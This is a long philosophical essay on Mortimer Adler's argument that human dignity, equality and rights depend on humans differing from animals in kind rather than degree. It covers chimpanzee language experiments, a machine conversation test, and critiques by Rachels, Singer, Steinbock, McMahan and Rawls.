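# Mortimer Adler on what follows for dignity, equality and rights if humans differ only in degree

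## Adler's question and the three ways humans might differ

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler (1902–2001) asks how human beings differ from animals and machines, and what would follow from each possible answer. Adler held that human dignity, equality and rights rest on a difference in kind between people and everything else on earth. If people differed from animals only in degree, he thought, nothing in principle would forbid treating some people the way animals are now treated.

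Adler worked at the University of Chicago from 1930 to 1952, where he and Robert Hutchins devised the Great Books program. He then founded the Institute for Philosophical Research, whose staff searched the philosophical literature for discussions of ideas such as freedom and justice. Academic philosophers kept their distance from him, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books of 21 November 1968 guessed that most of them regarded him as "at best a denizen of the twilight zone", but found the book lucid, well informed and worth arguing with.

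The book grew out of five lectures Adler gave at the University of Chicago in 1966, the second series of Encyclopaedia Britannica lectures there. Radio listeners heard them that July and August as *Mortimer Adler lectures* (1966). After an introductory part, Part Two covers how humans differ, and Part Three covers what difference the answer makes. In the opening chapter, which a journal of Adler's followers reprinted in 2011 as *The Question About Man*, Adler explains why Part Two is worth reading. He calls its question a "vital option", William James's phrase, because the answer changes how people act and what they believe.

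Philosophers had usually asked what man is, and many had tried to answer by examining human beings in isolation. Adler asked instead how humans differ from other things, which requires a comparison based on data. He called this a "mixed question", meaning that scientists have to supply the evidence, while philosophers work out which answers are possible and what would count in favor of each.

### Degree and kind

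Two things differ in degree when they have the same trait and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a trait that the other lacks. In *The continuity of nature*, the first of the lectures, Adler (1966) added the condition that intermediates are always possible between things that differ in degree but never between things that differ in kind.

Adler used numbers to illustrate the point, an example that The New York Review of Books picked out. The fraction 1/2 lies between 2/5 and 3/5, 9/20 lies between 2/5 and 1/2, and so on forever, but no whole number lies between 6 and 7.

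Because of the condition about intermediates, Adler also counted merely "apparent" differences in kind as differences in degree. A difference in kind is only apparent when intermediates are possible but missing. Adler compared this to a rainbow with some of its bands blacked out. The remaining colors look like separate kinds, but they run into one another again once the blackouts are removed. He read Darwin's account of species in the same way. The intermediate varieties died out, and the gap they left looks like a difference in kind, but since they could exist, and once did, the surviving species differ only in degree.

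Real differences in kind come in two sorts. A superficial one is fully explained by an underlying difference in degree. Adler's standard example is ice, water and steam. One can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe steam, but they differ underneath only in how their molecules move. Judith Economos set out this structure in symbols in a RAND Corporation paper, *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). In her scheme, P is a property that comes in degrees and Q is an all-or-nothing property. If x has Q and y lacks it because x's amount of P is above some threshold and y's is below it, then x and y differ superficially in kind.

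For humans, P would be the size and complexity of the brain, and Q would be the power of conceptual thought, the ability to think about what is not, or cannot be, perceived. Ape and human brains lie on one scale, but only human brains are above the threshold at which conceptual thought appears. "Superficial" is an unfortunate word for this difference because it suggests something trivial or illusory. Adler meant a real difference that has an ordinary physical explanation.

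A radical difference in kind has no such explanation. The brain would be necessary but not sufficient for conceptual thought, and Adler thought the other requirement would have to be non-material. He knew how odd this would make human beings, since their difference would be the only break in the continuity of nature. In *Intellect* (1990; one chapter republished in 2020), he hesitated to offer any other example of a radical difference from physics or the rest of biology, because someone could probably find an underlying difference in degree.

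### The verdict from speech, and the chimpanzees

In *Man and brute*, the second lecture, Adler (1966) found scientists of the time split over whether humans differ from other animals in kind or only in degree. Students of human evolution such as George Gaylord Simpson, Ernst Mayr and Julian Huxley wrote that humans do things no other animal does at all, while nearly all laboratory psychologists thought the difference was one of degree. Adler could find scientists who disputed each proposed uniquely human trait, including toolmaking, law, art, ritual, conscience and a culture that accumulates over generations, except propositional speech, the use of sentences to state, ask and argue rather than to signal. He called agreement on propositional speech "universal", meaning only that he had found no dissent in the literature.

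Adler inferred from speech that humans think in concepts. He applied a rule of parsimony. Because concepts cannot be observed, a creature should be credited with them only if its behavior cannot be explained without them. He thought that human conversation, unlike animal behavior, passes this test.

In *The difference it makes* (1966), the closing lecture, Adler concluded that humans do differ in kind from other animals. He called this conclusion tentative because it rested on the evidence then available, and the discovery that chimpanzees or dolphins could speak in sentences, even a little, would overturn it. His bleakest pages, about what would follow if humans differ only in degree, describe a possibility that he thought the evidence was against.

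New evidence appeared within a few years. Eugene Linden's *Apes, Men, and Language* (1974) reported that human trainers had taught chimpanzees to use signs, apparently as words, and took this as support for a difference in degree. Adler replied around 1975 in *The Confusion of the Animalists*, which his followers reprinted in 2005. "Animalists" was his name for people who hold that humans and animals differ only in degree.

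Despite its scornful title, the essay concedes a good deal. Adler granted that chimpanzees can learn signs that name things and combine them into statements and questions. He added that honeybees also make statements when they dance. In 1966, his one undisputed fact had been "Only humans make sentences", which was now false as worded. Adler admitted that his earlier account contained "inaccuracies and imprecisions" and restated the difference between humans and other animals more narrowly.

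The new line depends on which words are learned and how. A child learns "dog" with a dog in front of her, but she can learn "kindergarten" without ever seeing one, by being told that it is a place where you go to play with other children. Adler thought that this second way of learning, naming by description, eventually lets people talk about things nobody can see, like justice or infinity. No chimpanzee had learned a word this way, or learned the small words that hold a sentence together, such as "if", "or" and the prepositions. Without those, Adler argued, a string of signs only resembles a sentence. Perceptual thought, which is recognizing and generalizing about things the senses can pick up, could explain everything the chimpanzees had done, so by the principle of parsimony we should not credit them with more.

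Adler said he would be proved wrong by a chimpanzee that learned names by description, including names for imperceptible things, and built grammatically complete sentences with them. He allowed that another twenty or a hundred years of experiments might produce such a chimpanzee. The astronomer Walter Orr Roberts once asked him what he would do if a chimpanzee stood up after a lecture and announced that it agreed with him. Adler said he would call the chimpanzee a fool or a liar, depending on whether it realized that its remark refuted the lecture.

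This reply is coherent, and better than most because it states what would refute it. But it weakens his case somewhat. In 1966 Adler could point to a fact that, as far as he knew, nobody disputed. By 1975 his case depended much more on his own distinction between perceptual and conceptual thought, and someone who suspects that one shades into the other has little reason to accept it. Adler became more certain with age. In *Intellect* he dared to say that no chimpanzee would ever learn a word by description, and he recalled having concluded in 1967 that the human difference was radical, although he had told an audience that year that the matter was undecided.

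### The conversation test

Adler addressed that audience at the Aspen Institute on 8 August 1967. The lecture, reprinted in 2007 under the book's title, is the clearest short statement of how he hoped to settle whether the difference is superficial or radical. Speech cannot settle it, since speech shows only that there is a difference in kind. Brain research can't settle it either, because everyone already agrees that the brain is necessary for thought, and Adler argued that learning more about how it works would never show that it is sufficient. A talking dolphin wouldn't help, because the dolphin might have a non-material factor as well.

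A machine is different because its builders know what went into it. Adler credited the idea to Descartes, who was sure that matter cannot think and challenged his opponents to build a machine that could converse as flexibly as people do. Alan Turing's imitation game provided rules for this challenge. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman behind a screen, both of whom may lie, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then replaces one of them. The machine passes if the interrogator can do no better than guess which one it is.

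Adler's test concerns the claim that nothing made wholly of matter can converse as humans do. A single machine that does so would refute the claim and show that the human difference in kind is superficial. One machine's failure proves very little, since the next might succeed, and even a long run of failures would make the claim only more probable, not certain. Adler expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years, and machines have since passed conversation tests of this general sort.

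His reviewers doubted that success would be as decisive as he supposed. The New York Review of Books pointed out that people can always argue about whether a machine has really passed. Even if one has, someone who believes that God supplies a soul when a child is conceived could say that engineers have stumbled on a second way of obtaining one. Adler dismissed this with a joke about a "spook" creeping into the machine while no one was looking, which is fair but isn't an argument. The test can remove the need for a non-material factor in explaining conversation, but it cannot show that no such factor exists.

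Adler also had a proof, derived from scholastic philosophy, that a machine would fail the test. He argued that concepts are universal, since the concept of a dog covers every dog, while whatever exists in matter is particular. Concepts therefore do not exist in matter, and the power of thinking with them cannot belong to a brain. Economos thought the conclusion did not follow. He replied that a speaker utters particular sounds that are tokens of an abstract word, and a brain could likewise think of universals by means of particular physical states. Economos took Adler's willingness to accept an experimental test as a sign that he was not altogether convinced by the proof. The reviewer in New York thought Adler was fully convinced but aware that few others would be. Adler promised to re-examine his premises if a machine passed.

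### Could anything stand in between?

The most damaging objection to the scheme concerns an earlier step, from degree to kind. By Adler's definition, a real difference in kind leaves no room for intermediates. Yet intermediates between humans and apes are easy to imagine. The New York Review of Books gives the examples of dolphins, or a lost tribe of Neanderthals, with the linguistic, technical and social abilities of a fairly bright four-year-old. Other creatures could fill the gaps above and below them. If such creatures are possible, the difference in kind between humans and apes is only apparent, like the gaps left by the blacked-out bands in the rainbow, and is really a difference in degree.

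Adler could answer that the four-year-old already has propositional speech. She learns words by description and says "if" and "not", so a dolphin with her abilities would have it too, and a creature without them would not. But this answer treats propositional speech as a single ability that arrives all at once. His own 1975 account divides it into several abilities, and a creature could conceivably have some of them and not others, or have one only weakly.

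Another solution is to drop the condition about intermediates. Adler's 1975 and 1990 definitions do not mention intermediates and require only that one thing have a trait that the other lacks entirely. But this makes differences in kind very common. As Economos observed, a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. So on the strict definition, humans may not differ in kind from apes. On the loose one they do, but so do many pairs of things that nobody would put in different moral classes. The reviewer suggested giving up the search for fixed essences in nature and accepting that a difference can matter a great deal while being, in Adler's terms, only apparent.

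Adler could not adopt that remedy, because he based the moral distinction between persons and things on the difference between degree and kind. In his view, persons have dignity and rights and others must treat them as ends, whereas people may own and use things. The distinction between superficial and radical differences in kind mattered to him mainly for science, philosophy and religion, although free will made it relevant to ethics too.

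| How humans differ from other animals | What Adler thought would follow |
|---|---|
| Only in degree | No line separates persons from things, so no principle forbids treating some people as animals. |
| In kind, superficially | Humans are persons in a reduced sense, with dignity but without free choice. |
| In kind, radically | Humans are persons in the full sense, with free choice, and natural causes cannot explain their origin. |

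## Why Adler rested dignity and rights on a difference in kind

Adler's book opens with a killing from *You Shall Know Them*, a 1952 novel by Vercors (the pen name of the French writer Jean Bruller). In the novel, scientists in New Guinea find living creatures halfway between apes and humans and nickname them "tropis". Australian industrialists plan to use the tropis as factory slaves. Douglas Templemore, a British journalist with the expedition, wants a court to rule on whether tropis are human. He has a surgeon inseminate a female tropi, Derry, with his sperm, brings mother and baby to London, has the baby christened, and kills him with strychnine. The police inspector thinks the body is a monkey's, but Templemore says he has killed his son and challenges the police to prove otherwise.

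In Adler's retelling, the judges hear scientists, philosophers and theologians argue about what makes a creature human, and come away bewildered. They still understand clearly that the answer determines whether Templemore is a murderer. Adler asks readers to imagine themselves on the tribunal and consider what behavior would convince them that tropis are human, and whether that finding would be enough for them to convict Templemore and campaign against the factories.

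Adler doesn't say how the novel ends. According to the plot summary in EBSCO's *You Shall Know Them by Vercors*, the court decides that what makes a creature human is a "spirit of religion". The domesticated tropis have no taboos or amulets and would fail this test, but the wild hill tropis smoke meat as a ritual, so the court declares the tropis human. It still acquits Templemore, because the ruling came after the killing.

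### The argument

In his closing lecture of 1966, Adler described his argument as having two premises, one about what ought to be and one about what is. It also needs a claim about the distinction between persons and things, so there are really three:

1. We ought to treat persons as ends, never merely as means. We need not treat things that way.
2. Human beings are persons. Other animals and machines are things.
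3. The distinction between person and thing is a distinction in kind or no distinction at all.

If humans differ from animals only in degree, then by premise 3 there is no distinction between persons and things. Premise 2 therefore fails, and the special treatment of humans loses what Adler called its "basis in fact". People could still believe that persons are ends, but they would have no way to say who the persons are.

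In Adler's view, persons may not enslave or eat one another, and must respect one another's lives and liberties. Only persons can suffer injustice. One can misuse or destroy a thing, but one can't murder it, slander it, lie to it or steal from it. Adler also based equality on personhood. People differ enormously in talent, but they are all equally persons, and this sameness in kind overrides their differences.

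An argument of this form can also support inequality. In *The Idea of Equality*, an essay first written for an Encyclopaedia Britannica annual, Bird and Adler (2020) point out that the classical case for equality has the same form as Aristotle's case for inequality. Aristotle thought that some men were in fact so unequal to others that they should be treated unequally. A defender of equality can accept his inference from how people are to how we should treat them, but dispute his facts. This helps explain why the facts mattered so much to Adler.

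However, a difference in kind doesn't by itself make humans superior. Spiders can spin silk and humans can't, but nobody concludes that spiders may use us as they please. *Man Alone of Animals*, a study of ancient claims about human uniqueness, places Adler in the tradition of human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a moral worth that no animal or machine shares. It reports that he thought superior beings should control inferior ones and use them as instruments, and that he cited Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics in support. For that principle to complete his argument, conceptual thought has to be better than what animals have, in a way that justifies using them. That is a moral judgment, which evidence about speech can't establish.

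### "We like the results"

Adler knew that many people would reject the whole approach, and he described their view. They hold that how we treat people and animals doesn't depend on how the two differ, and that we treat people better out of feeling, or because "we like the results". On this view, we can cite a difference in kind if one turns up, and otherwise say that one sort of treatment suits our own species and another suits the rest.

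Adler granted that people can justify their conduct in these ways, but he objected that such justifications are ad hoc rationalizations of what people already want to do, and so can support opposite policies equally well. Someone who wants to protect all humans can point out that they belong to one species. Someone who wants to enslave some of them can accept this and add that some members of the species are superior in degree to others. Adler argued that a principle applied to the facts cannot be used to support opposite policies, because if it supports one it rules out the other. He said that he had no room in the lecture to defend this further, and that his later conclusions would interest only those who agreed.

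The reply succeeds against "we like the results," because slave owners liked their results too. Whether the results are good also depends on whose interests count. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) considers whether loyalty to our own species does good overall. It encourages people to care for humans with severe cognitive impairments, but it also encourages them to ignore the interests of animals. Because far more animals lose out than humans benefit, he doubts that this loyalty does more good than harm.

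Adler's reply is much weaker against the appeal to species. That appeal combines a principle, "Treat every member of *Homo sapiens* as an end", with a fact about who belongs to the species. Nobody who sticks to that principle can own slaves. Adler's slave owner can do so only by adopting a different principle, that superiority in degree justifies using others, and people can replace Adler's own principle just as easily. Adler needed to show that species membership is the wrong kind of fact for morality to depend on. In Aspen, he asserted that bodily differences between humans and other animals would be "devoid of moral significance" without a psychological difference in kind, but this is close to restating his position.

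A better defense of the species view compares it to friendship. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1988) discussed humans whose intellects do not surpass a chimpanzee's. He suggested that we owe them special treatment because they are ours, much as we owe things to a friend because of a shared past rather than the friend's qualities.

McMahan thinks that sharing a species is the wrong sort of relationship to justify treating an impaired human better than an animal. Parenthood is close and personal, while sharing a species is a matter of genealogy, genetics or the capacity to interbreed, which makes it more like sharing a race. He also imagines Martians who are capable of morality. If the only reason to treat the impaired human better is that she is one of us, the Martians don't have that reason, because she isn't one of them. At most they should spare her for our sake,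 as they might spare our pets.

The Martian example supports Adler in one respect. He wanted a dignity that anyone would have to respect, and membership in a clan can't provide it. But the example doesn't help him establish a difference in kind. McMahan concludes that the fundamental reasons not to kill or harm someone come from what that individual is like.

### Animals can suffer

According to the second half of Premise 1, we need not treat things as ends. This is harmless when applied to stones but not to pigs, because pigs can suffer. The New York Review of Books remarked that Adler plainly did not regard the capacity for suffering as the basic condition for belonging to the moral community, or he would have paid more attention to the claims of animals. If suffering gives a pig a claim on us, then a being can have moral status, meaning that it counts for its own sake, without being a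 person, which Adler's division into persons and things does not allow.

In his 1975 essay on the chimpanzees, Adler wrote that people who treat animals cruelly or destroy them wantonly do moral damage to themselves, and that many moral rules concern the proper use of things. This is an odd reason to condemn cruelty. If kicking a dog damages someone's character more than kicking a football does, that is surely because the dog feels it, and in that case the dog's pain already matters before we consider anyone's character.

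In the same essay, Adler treats rights as all or nothing. He argued that if animals had inherent dignity and rights even to some degree, killing them for food would be murder and putting them to work would be slavery. That doesn't follow, because an ox might have a right not to be tortured without having a right not to be owned. Adler had allowed for this in 1967, when he asked whether animals have no rights at all or merely none that would protect them from being "owned and used as chattels". By 1975 he had dropped the second option.

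Suffering isn't a sufficient basis either, because it doesn't explain what would be wrong with killing someone painlessly or owning a contented slave. Most people think both are very wrong. Bennett describes the ordinary view as a matter of weighing. Most of us think that animal suffering counts, so we need an "On the other hand..." to explain why it counts for less than ours. A difference in kind could provide that explanation, and Bennett agreed with Adler that such a difference exists. But a reason to give animals less weight doesn't by itself justify a rule that treats them as things.

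### Rachels and the individual

The philosopher James Rachels (1990), in *Created from Animals*, argued that morality doesn't need Adler's difference in kind. Like Adler, he thought the old belief in human specialness could not survive if humans are continuous with the other animals. Some of his religious opponents agree. Stephen Bauer (2006), in *Moral Implications of Darwinian Evolution for Human Preference Based in Christian Ethics*, a dissertation at a Seventh-day Adventist seminary, concluded that Rachels was essentially right about evolution's effect on traditional Christian ethics. Rachels and Adler disagreed about what should replace the belief in human specialness.

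His proposal, moral individualism, was that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. If certain characteristics make it wrong to do something to a human, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has those characteristics.

Different characteristics can then matter for different kinds of treatment. The ability to feel pain bears on whether we may hurt a creature, and the ability to make plans may bear on whether we may kill it. Some of these abilities come in degrees, and a creature that has less of one may have a weaker claim, but that doesn't make it a mere thing.

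This is a serious problem for premise 3, and I think the deepest one is the way Adler makes dignity depend on a comparison.

 

Suppose the reason it is wrong to enslave a woman is that she can run her own life. If dolphins turn out to be able to run theirs, they too have a claim to freedom, and her claim is as strong as before. Adler's argument works only if she loses her claim once enough other creatures share the ability, and premise 1 doesn't explain why she would.

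Bennett also attacked the same premise, writing in letters to Adler that the difference between kind and degree is itself one of degree. Adler protested that this would abolish differences in kind. Bennett replied that tall and short men differ only in degree, and there are still tall men. If Bennett is right, there are other options besides a difference in kind and no distinction at all.

However, moral individualism implies that if we may do something to an animal because it lacks certain characteristics, then, other things being equal, we may do it to a human who lacks them too. Rachels accepted this. He denied that an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, who will never have a life with a story to it, deserves more respect than an intelligent chimpanzee. McMahan admits that almost everyone stops accepting moral individualism at this point.

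Adler has trouble here as well, since some humans will never speak or think in concepts. The New York Review of Books observed that even on his principles, animals have as secure a claim as humans with the most severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia. A common defense appeals to the nature of the species. A chapter published by the President's Council on Bioethics holds that every human being has the natural capacity to reason and choose, including those who cannot immediately exercise it. Vercors's court reasoned similarly when it freed the domesticated tropis because of a ritual that only the hill tropis performed.

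McMahan replies that what is typical of a species need not be part of every member's nature. He imagines that all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one woman whom God happened to create without original sin. Most people would say that God should judge her as she is, rather than send her to hell because she belongs to a sinful kind. Appealing to someone's species seems much less attractive when it lowers their status than when it raises it.

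Bennett recounts a different answer from Leibniz. A human who shows no sign of reason may still have a rational soul that something keeps hidden, and it is safer to baptize a creature without a soul than to slaughter one that has it. Adler could say something similar if the human difference is radical, but not if it is only superficial, because then there is no hidden soul to appeal to.

### The philosophical vegetarian

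Adler saw that his readers might instead raise the status of animals. In the opening chapter, he asks those who condemn slavery whether slave owners merely had their facts wrong, or would have been wrong even if their slaves really had been inferior. Suppose a reader answers that they would have been wrong regardless, because no difference in degree, however large, justifies such a difference in treatment. The reader then needs a reason to apply that rule only to humans. Without one, if humans differ from animals only in degree, the reader has to agree with the "philosophical vegetarian", who finds eating meat as repugnant as cannibalism. On this view, hunters are murderers. Adler sets aside the killing of animals that attack people or carry disease, and asks about killing for sport and in medical research.

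Adler then asks the reader to consider what he calls the opposite point of view, that only a difference in kind can justify treating humans and animals so differently. The two views are less opposed than he suggests, because Adler and the vegetarian both deny that a difference in degree is enough. They disagree about whether humans and animals differ only in degree. Adler thought the evidence showed a difference in kind, so he could condemn slavery and still eat meat.

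Adler never argues in the chapter that the vegetarian is mistaken about animals. He presents vegetarianism as an unwelcome consequence and relies on readers not wanting to accept it, which is uncomfortably close to choosing a principle because we like the results. If the evidence turns against a difference in kind, the rule he shares with the vegetarian would require us to stop treating animals as things, but would not permit us to start treating people as things. To reach his grim conclusion, Adler has to add that people are right to treat animals as they now do. In Aspen, he did put the point conditionally: *if* superiority in degree justifies our treatment of animals, it would equally justify superior people in treating inferior people that way. The vegetarian denies that superiority in degree justifies our treatment of animals.

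### A separate question of fact

About halfway through the opening chapter, Adler asks whether readers want justice to prevail in human affairs, then tells them that this brings them back to a "central question of fact", how humans differ from other animals. Wanting justice doesn't answer that question, and Adler doesn't argue that humans must differ in kind because the alternative is terrible. That would be a bad argument, since a terrible conclusion can follow from a true belief.

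Adler cared which answer was true. In a 1952 address, reprinted in The Great Ideas Online (2022), he called respect for human dignity "the very basis of a free society" and quoted Eisenhower's charge that communism regards man as "an animal creature of the state". In the book he admits that some of his opening questions may assume answers to others, and he promises to examine those assumptions later. Readers have good reason to check that he does. But when he described to his Aspen audience what might follow if humans differ only in degree, he presented it as something future evidence might force them to face.

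## The warning about superior and inferior people

Adler warned his Aspen audience about equality, which he thought people have only as persons, whatever their talents. Bird and Adler give the example of the President, who has far more power than an ordinary voter but is no more a citizen, because power comes in degrees and citizenship doesn't. Adler thought personhood doesn't come in degrees either, so the brilliant and the dull have the same rights.

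If humans differ from animals only in degree, personhood no longer sets humans apart, and only their unequal abilities remain. Adler read his audience several paragraphs from the forthcoming book about what could follow. We harness animals, butcher them and destroy them as pests, and we defend this by saying that we are superior to them. If that superiority is only a matter of degree, some people have the same sort of superiority over other people. The gap between the most and least able humans might even be wider than the gap between the least able humans and some animals. Adler argued that if our superiority justifies how we treat animals, it would equally justify superior people in treating inferior people the same way, including through slavery and genocide.

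Adler gave the examples of slave owners through history, who called their slaves barbarians or natural slaves; American and South African segregationists, who claimed that black people were markedly inferior; and the Nazis, who said the same of Jews and Slavs. He asked what would be "wrong in principle" with each group's policies if their factual claims were true and humans differed from animals only in degree.

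Adler thought it was not enough to reply that claims of racial inferiority are false, because even if no race is inferior to another, some individuals are far more able than others. He imagined a dangerously overcrowded future in which accurate scientific measurement has replaced race as the way of dividing humanity into an elite and "the human scum". The elite, made up of mathematicians, scientists and technologists, has a global monopoly of force. Adler asked what would be wrong in principle with the elite exterminating the lower half of mankind to give themselves more room.

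Adler's scenario does not rely on the racist's mistake of ranking individuals by their group. Suppose one group scores from 30 to 95 on some test of ability and another scores from 35 to 100. A law that puts the first group under the second would put some people who score 95 under people who score 35. Someone who really believed that the more able should rule would have to oppose that law, but could support the elite in Adler's scenario.

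One could still question the measurements. Bird and Adler recount Rousseau's reply to Aristotle, that slaves look and act like slaves because people have treated them as slaves. Likewise, an accurate test might measure the effects of bad schools and poor food. This is a good reason to distrust the elite, but it doesn't answer Adler's question, because some differences in ability would surely remain even if everyone had been treated well.

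### The line from the "Nuremberg decrees"

Adler supported his warning with a sentence from what he called one of the Nuremberg decrees. According to that sentence, the "superior races" are further from the "lowest forms still called human" than the lowest humans are from the highest monkeys.

The attribution looks wrong, because the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 were statutes and don't compare anyone with monkeys. They took German citizenship from Jews, according to a trial record in the Mazal Library, and banned marriages between Jews and non-Jews, according to Pauer-Studer (2025) in *Sources of the Nazi racial ideology*.

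A speech is a likelier source. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IV*, Hitler gave one on this theme on 3 September 1933, at the close of the party rally in Nuremberg. American prosecutors quoted from it in 1947 at the trial of officers of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that murdered civilians behind the Eastern front. In the transcript published by Harvard Law School, Hitler speaks of a "higher race", "races of unequal value" and a right "founded on reason". Adler's sentence would fit in this speech, but the connection is a guess.

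Whoever said it, the sentence compares two distances and suggests that the lowest humans therefore belong with the monkeys. That follows only if distance is what matters.

### A scale with a cut-off

Suppose that animals score between 0 and 25 on some ability and humans score between 30 and 100. The lowest-scoring human is then 5 points above the highest-scoring animal and 70 points below the highest-scoring human, which is roughly the pattern described in the Nazi sentence.

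Now suppose that we may use any creature that we outscore by a large enough margin. If the person who scores 30 may use the animal that scores 25, a margin of 5 must be enough. But then someone who scores 100 may use everybody who scores 95 or less. To protect all humans from one another, the margin would have to be more than 70, and then people who score 70 or less could not use any animal, even one that scores 0. No margin lets every human use every animal while protecting every human from the rest. Adler was right at least that if being superior by some amount justifies using others, people are in danger too.

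But a rule could use a threshold instead of margins, so that everyone who scores above 28 counts equally. All the humans and none of the animals would pass, and the 70 points between the highest and lowest humans would make no difference. Adler's own example of ice and water shows why the distances needn't matter. Water at 1°C is liquid, just like water at 99°C, even though it is much closer in temperature to ice at −1°C.

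The American philosopher John Rawls defended a rule of this sort in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the relevant trait a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because all the points inside are equally inside, although some are nearer the center. Rawls thought that people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, and that people with greater capacities are not owed more.

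In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Richard Arneson (1999) raised an objection. If these capacities matter so much that anyone below the minimum lacks equal status, why doesn't having more of them above the minimum earn a higher status? Setting a cut-off means ignoring the differences above it, but doesn't explain why we should ignore them.

An example in Bird and Adler shows how this could go wrong. A college rejects applicants who score below 1200 on its aptitude tests. John scores 1300 and Jane 1250, so both pass, but when the college has to choose between them, it takes John for his higher score. They were equally eligible only while there were enough places. Adler's elite could likewise argue that people count as equals only until the planet becomes overcrowded.

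Ian Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, offered some support for Rawls by suggesting that respecting people involves treating them as opaque. Once we know that someone meets the minimum, we decline to grade how well they reason or choose. That seems right about how a government should treat its citizens, and it would forbid the elite's measurements. It is less clear that it would persuade the elite, who want to know why they should not measure people.

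Adler's superficial difference in kind is a threshold of this sort. If conceptual thought appears at 28, a cut-off there isn't arbitrary, because creatures below it can't think conceptually at all.

Adler was inconsistent about whether a superficial difference in kind, one that arises from an underlying difference in degree, would be enough to justify treating creatures differently. In the opening chapter, he groups such differences with plain differences in degree and asks whether either could justify it. In Aspen, he allowed that a superficial difference would seem to preserve the distinction between persons and things, but then set against this the traditional view that a person also needs free will. If he accepts that a superficial difference is enough, his warning applies only if no morally important power appears anywhere on the scale. If he rejects this, he needs to explain why a power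 matters less when brains can account for it, since enslaved people lose their freedom whether or not their minds are material.

A difference in kind wouldn't stop the elite either. They could claim a second threshold at 90, above which people can do mathematics that nobody below can follow. That would also be a power that some people have and others lack. Calling a difference one "in kind" doesn't show that it matters morally, so to resist them Adler needs a moral argument about what conceptual thought is for, one that explains why the first threshold matters morally and the second doesn't.

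### Singer's rule and Steinbock's reply

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer agreed with Adler that equality shouldn't depend on winning arguments about racial differences. In a passage from *Animal Liberation* (1975), quoted in Steinbock's *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978), he said that if someone found evidence of genetic differences in ability between races or sexes, we should reply that the claim to equality never depended on ability, rather than insist that the evidence must be wrong. He called equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact."

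The ideal prescribes equal consideration of interests. A certain amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it, so neither a high test score nor membership in *Homo sapiens* makes anyone's pain count for more. Equal consideration needn't lead to equal treatment. Dogs have no use for a vote, and Singer thought discussing a dog's right to vote would be as absurd as discussing a man's right to an abortion.

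Adler would say that such a prescription has no basis in fact, but Singer relies on the fact that people and animals can suffer. He adds a moral rule about how to count suffering, just as Adler adds the rule that persons are ends. Neither rule follows from the facts alone, and Singer's rule works even if humans differ from animals only in degree.

His answer to the elite is that the people in the lower half have interests too, and their interest in staying alive matters far more than anyone's interest in breathing more comfortably. This seems to me the best reply to the scenario as Adler tells it, but it is weaker if we make the scenario worse. Equal consideration requires us to count everyone's interests, but it doesn't rule out sacrificing someone after we have counted them. Singer also conceded, as Steinbock points out, that we may value a normal human's life above an animal's, provided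 that we count their suffering equally. If greater abilities can make a human life more valuable than a pig's, the elite will ask why greater abilities can't also make one human life more valuable than another.

Steinbock, an American philosopher, thought Singer gave animals' interests too much weight. On Singer's view, she argued, feeding starving children before starving dogs is like a Catholic charity feeding Catholics first. She would admire the charity more if it fed all children alike, but not if it fed children and dogs in order of arrival. She admitted that such feelings prove little, since Huck Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery.

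So she looked for reasons. People can be responsible for what they do, and they can help others simply because they recognize their need. We can't reason with rats that bite our children. People also want to pursue their own purposes and not be instruments of someone else's will, a point she took from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Slavery is therefore an affront to a human being, even when the master is kind, in a way it couldn't be to a cow.

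Singer had argued that because we reject a social hierarchy based on intelligence, intelligence must be irrelevant to equality. Steinbock, drawing on Kevin Donaghy, replied that this doesn't follow. We can require the minimum intelligence needed for the capacities that matter morally without ranking everyone above that minimum. This is the same kind of threshold as the cut-off at 28, but Steinbock also explains why the line is where it is.

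The account is strongest when it appeals to the wish not to be someone's instrument. We have no reason to think that people who score 30 mind being enslaved any less than people who score 100, so Arneson's question is less of a problem here than it is for accounts based on intelligence or the sense of justice. Steinbock also didn't draw the boundary exactly around the human species. She allowed that chimpanzees who had learned a language might have the concepts needed for moral motives, and that some animals might have an interest in freedom that we should consider.

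### Humans without conceptual thought

The invented scale made this easier by starting humans at 30. Newborn babies can't think in concepts, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. If conceptual thought makes someone a person, these humans don't seem to count as persons.

Donaghy accepted part of this. He thought that killing a normally intelligent person was far more serious than killing someone with fewer intellectual capacities than an adult pig. Steinbock said he had missed the point, which is whether killing the less intelligent human would be *less* serious than killing the pig. She doubted that anyone could find a morally relevant difference to justify experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human with less capacity for reasoning. She appealed instead to our sense of obligation to people who depend on our care, and to the thought "That could be me". She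 granted that her horror at experiments on disabled people might not be a moral emotion. Her argument leaves the protection of disabled people resting largely on other people's sympathy.

Rawls accounted for babies better because he required only the capacity for moral personality, whether or not it had developed yet. He acknowledged that people who permanently lack this capacity present a difficulty, but set it aside.

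Adler's answer also relies on capacities that haven't developed. In *Human Nature, Nurture and Culture* (2006), an address written around 1990, he said that human nature consists of potentialities that all members of the species share. He gave the example of a newborn, who would learn the language of any human society it was placed in. The differences among languages are therefore superficial compared with the potential for learning all of them. He concluded that all human beings are equal in just one respect, as members of the species, and that this holds "without any exception".

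This works fairly well for the newborn, who does have the potential. One can still ask why the potential for a power should bring the rights that go with the power itself. A first-year medical student is a potential surgeon, but we don't let her operate. Adler could reply that a baby's right to life protects the process by which the baby becomes able to think, so it makes no sense to withhold the right until that process is finished.

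The reply does not cover a child whose brain will never support conceptual thought. Adler said that people possess the common human potentialities in different degrees, which can account for a mild disability but not for the complete absence of a potentiality. In the same address he said that whatever totally lacks intellect and free will is a thing. By that definition the child is a thing and differs in kind from her parents. Adler can't keep that definition and also say that all humans are equal without exception, unless the potential belongs to the species rather than to each member.

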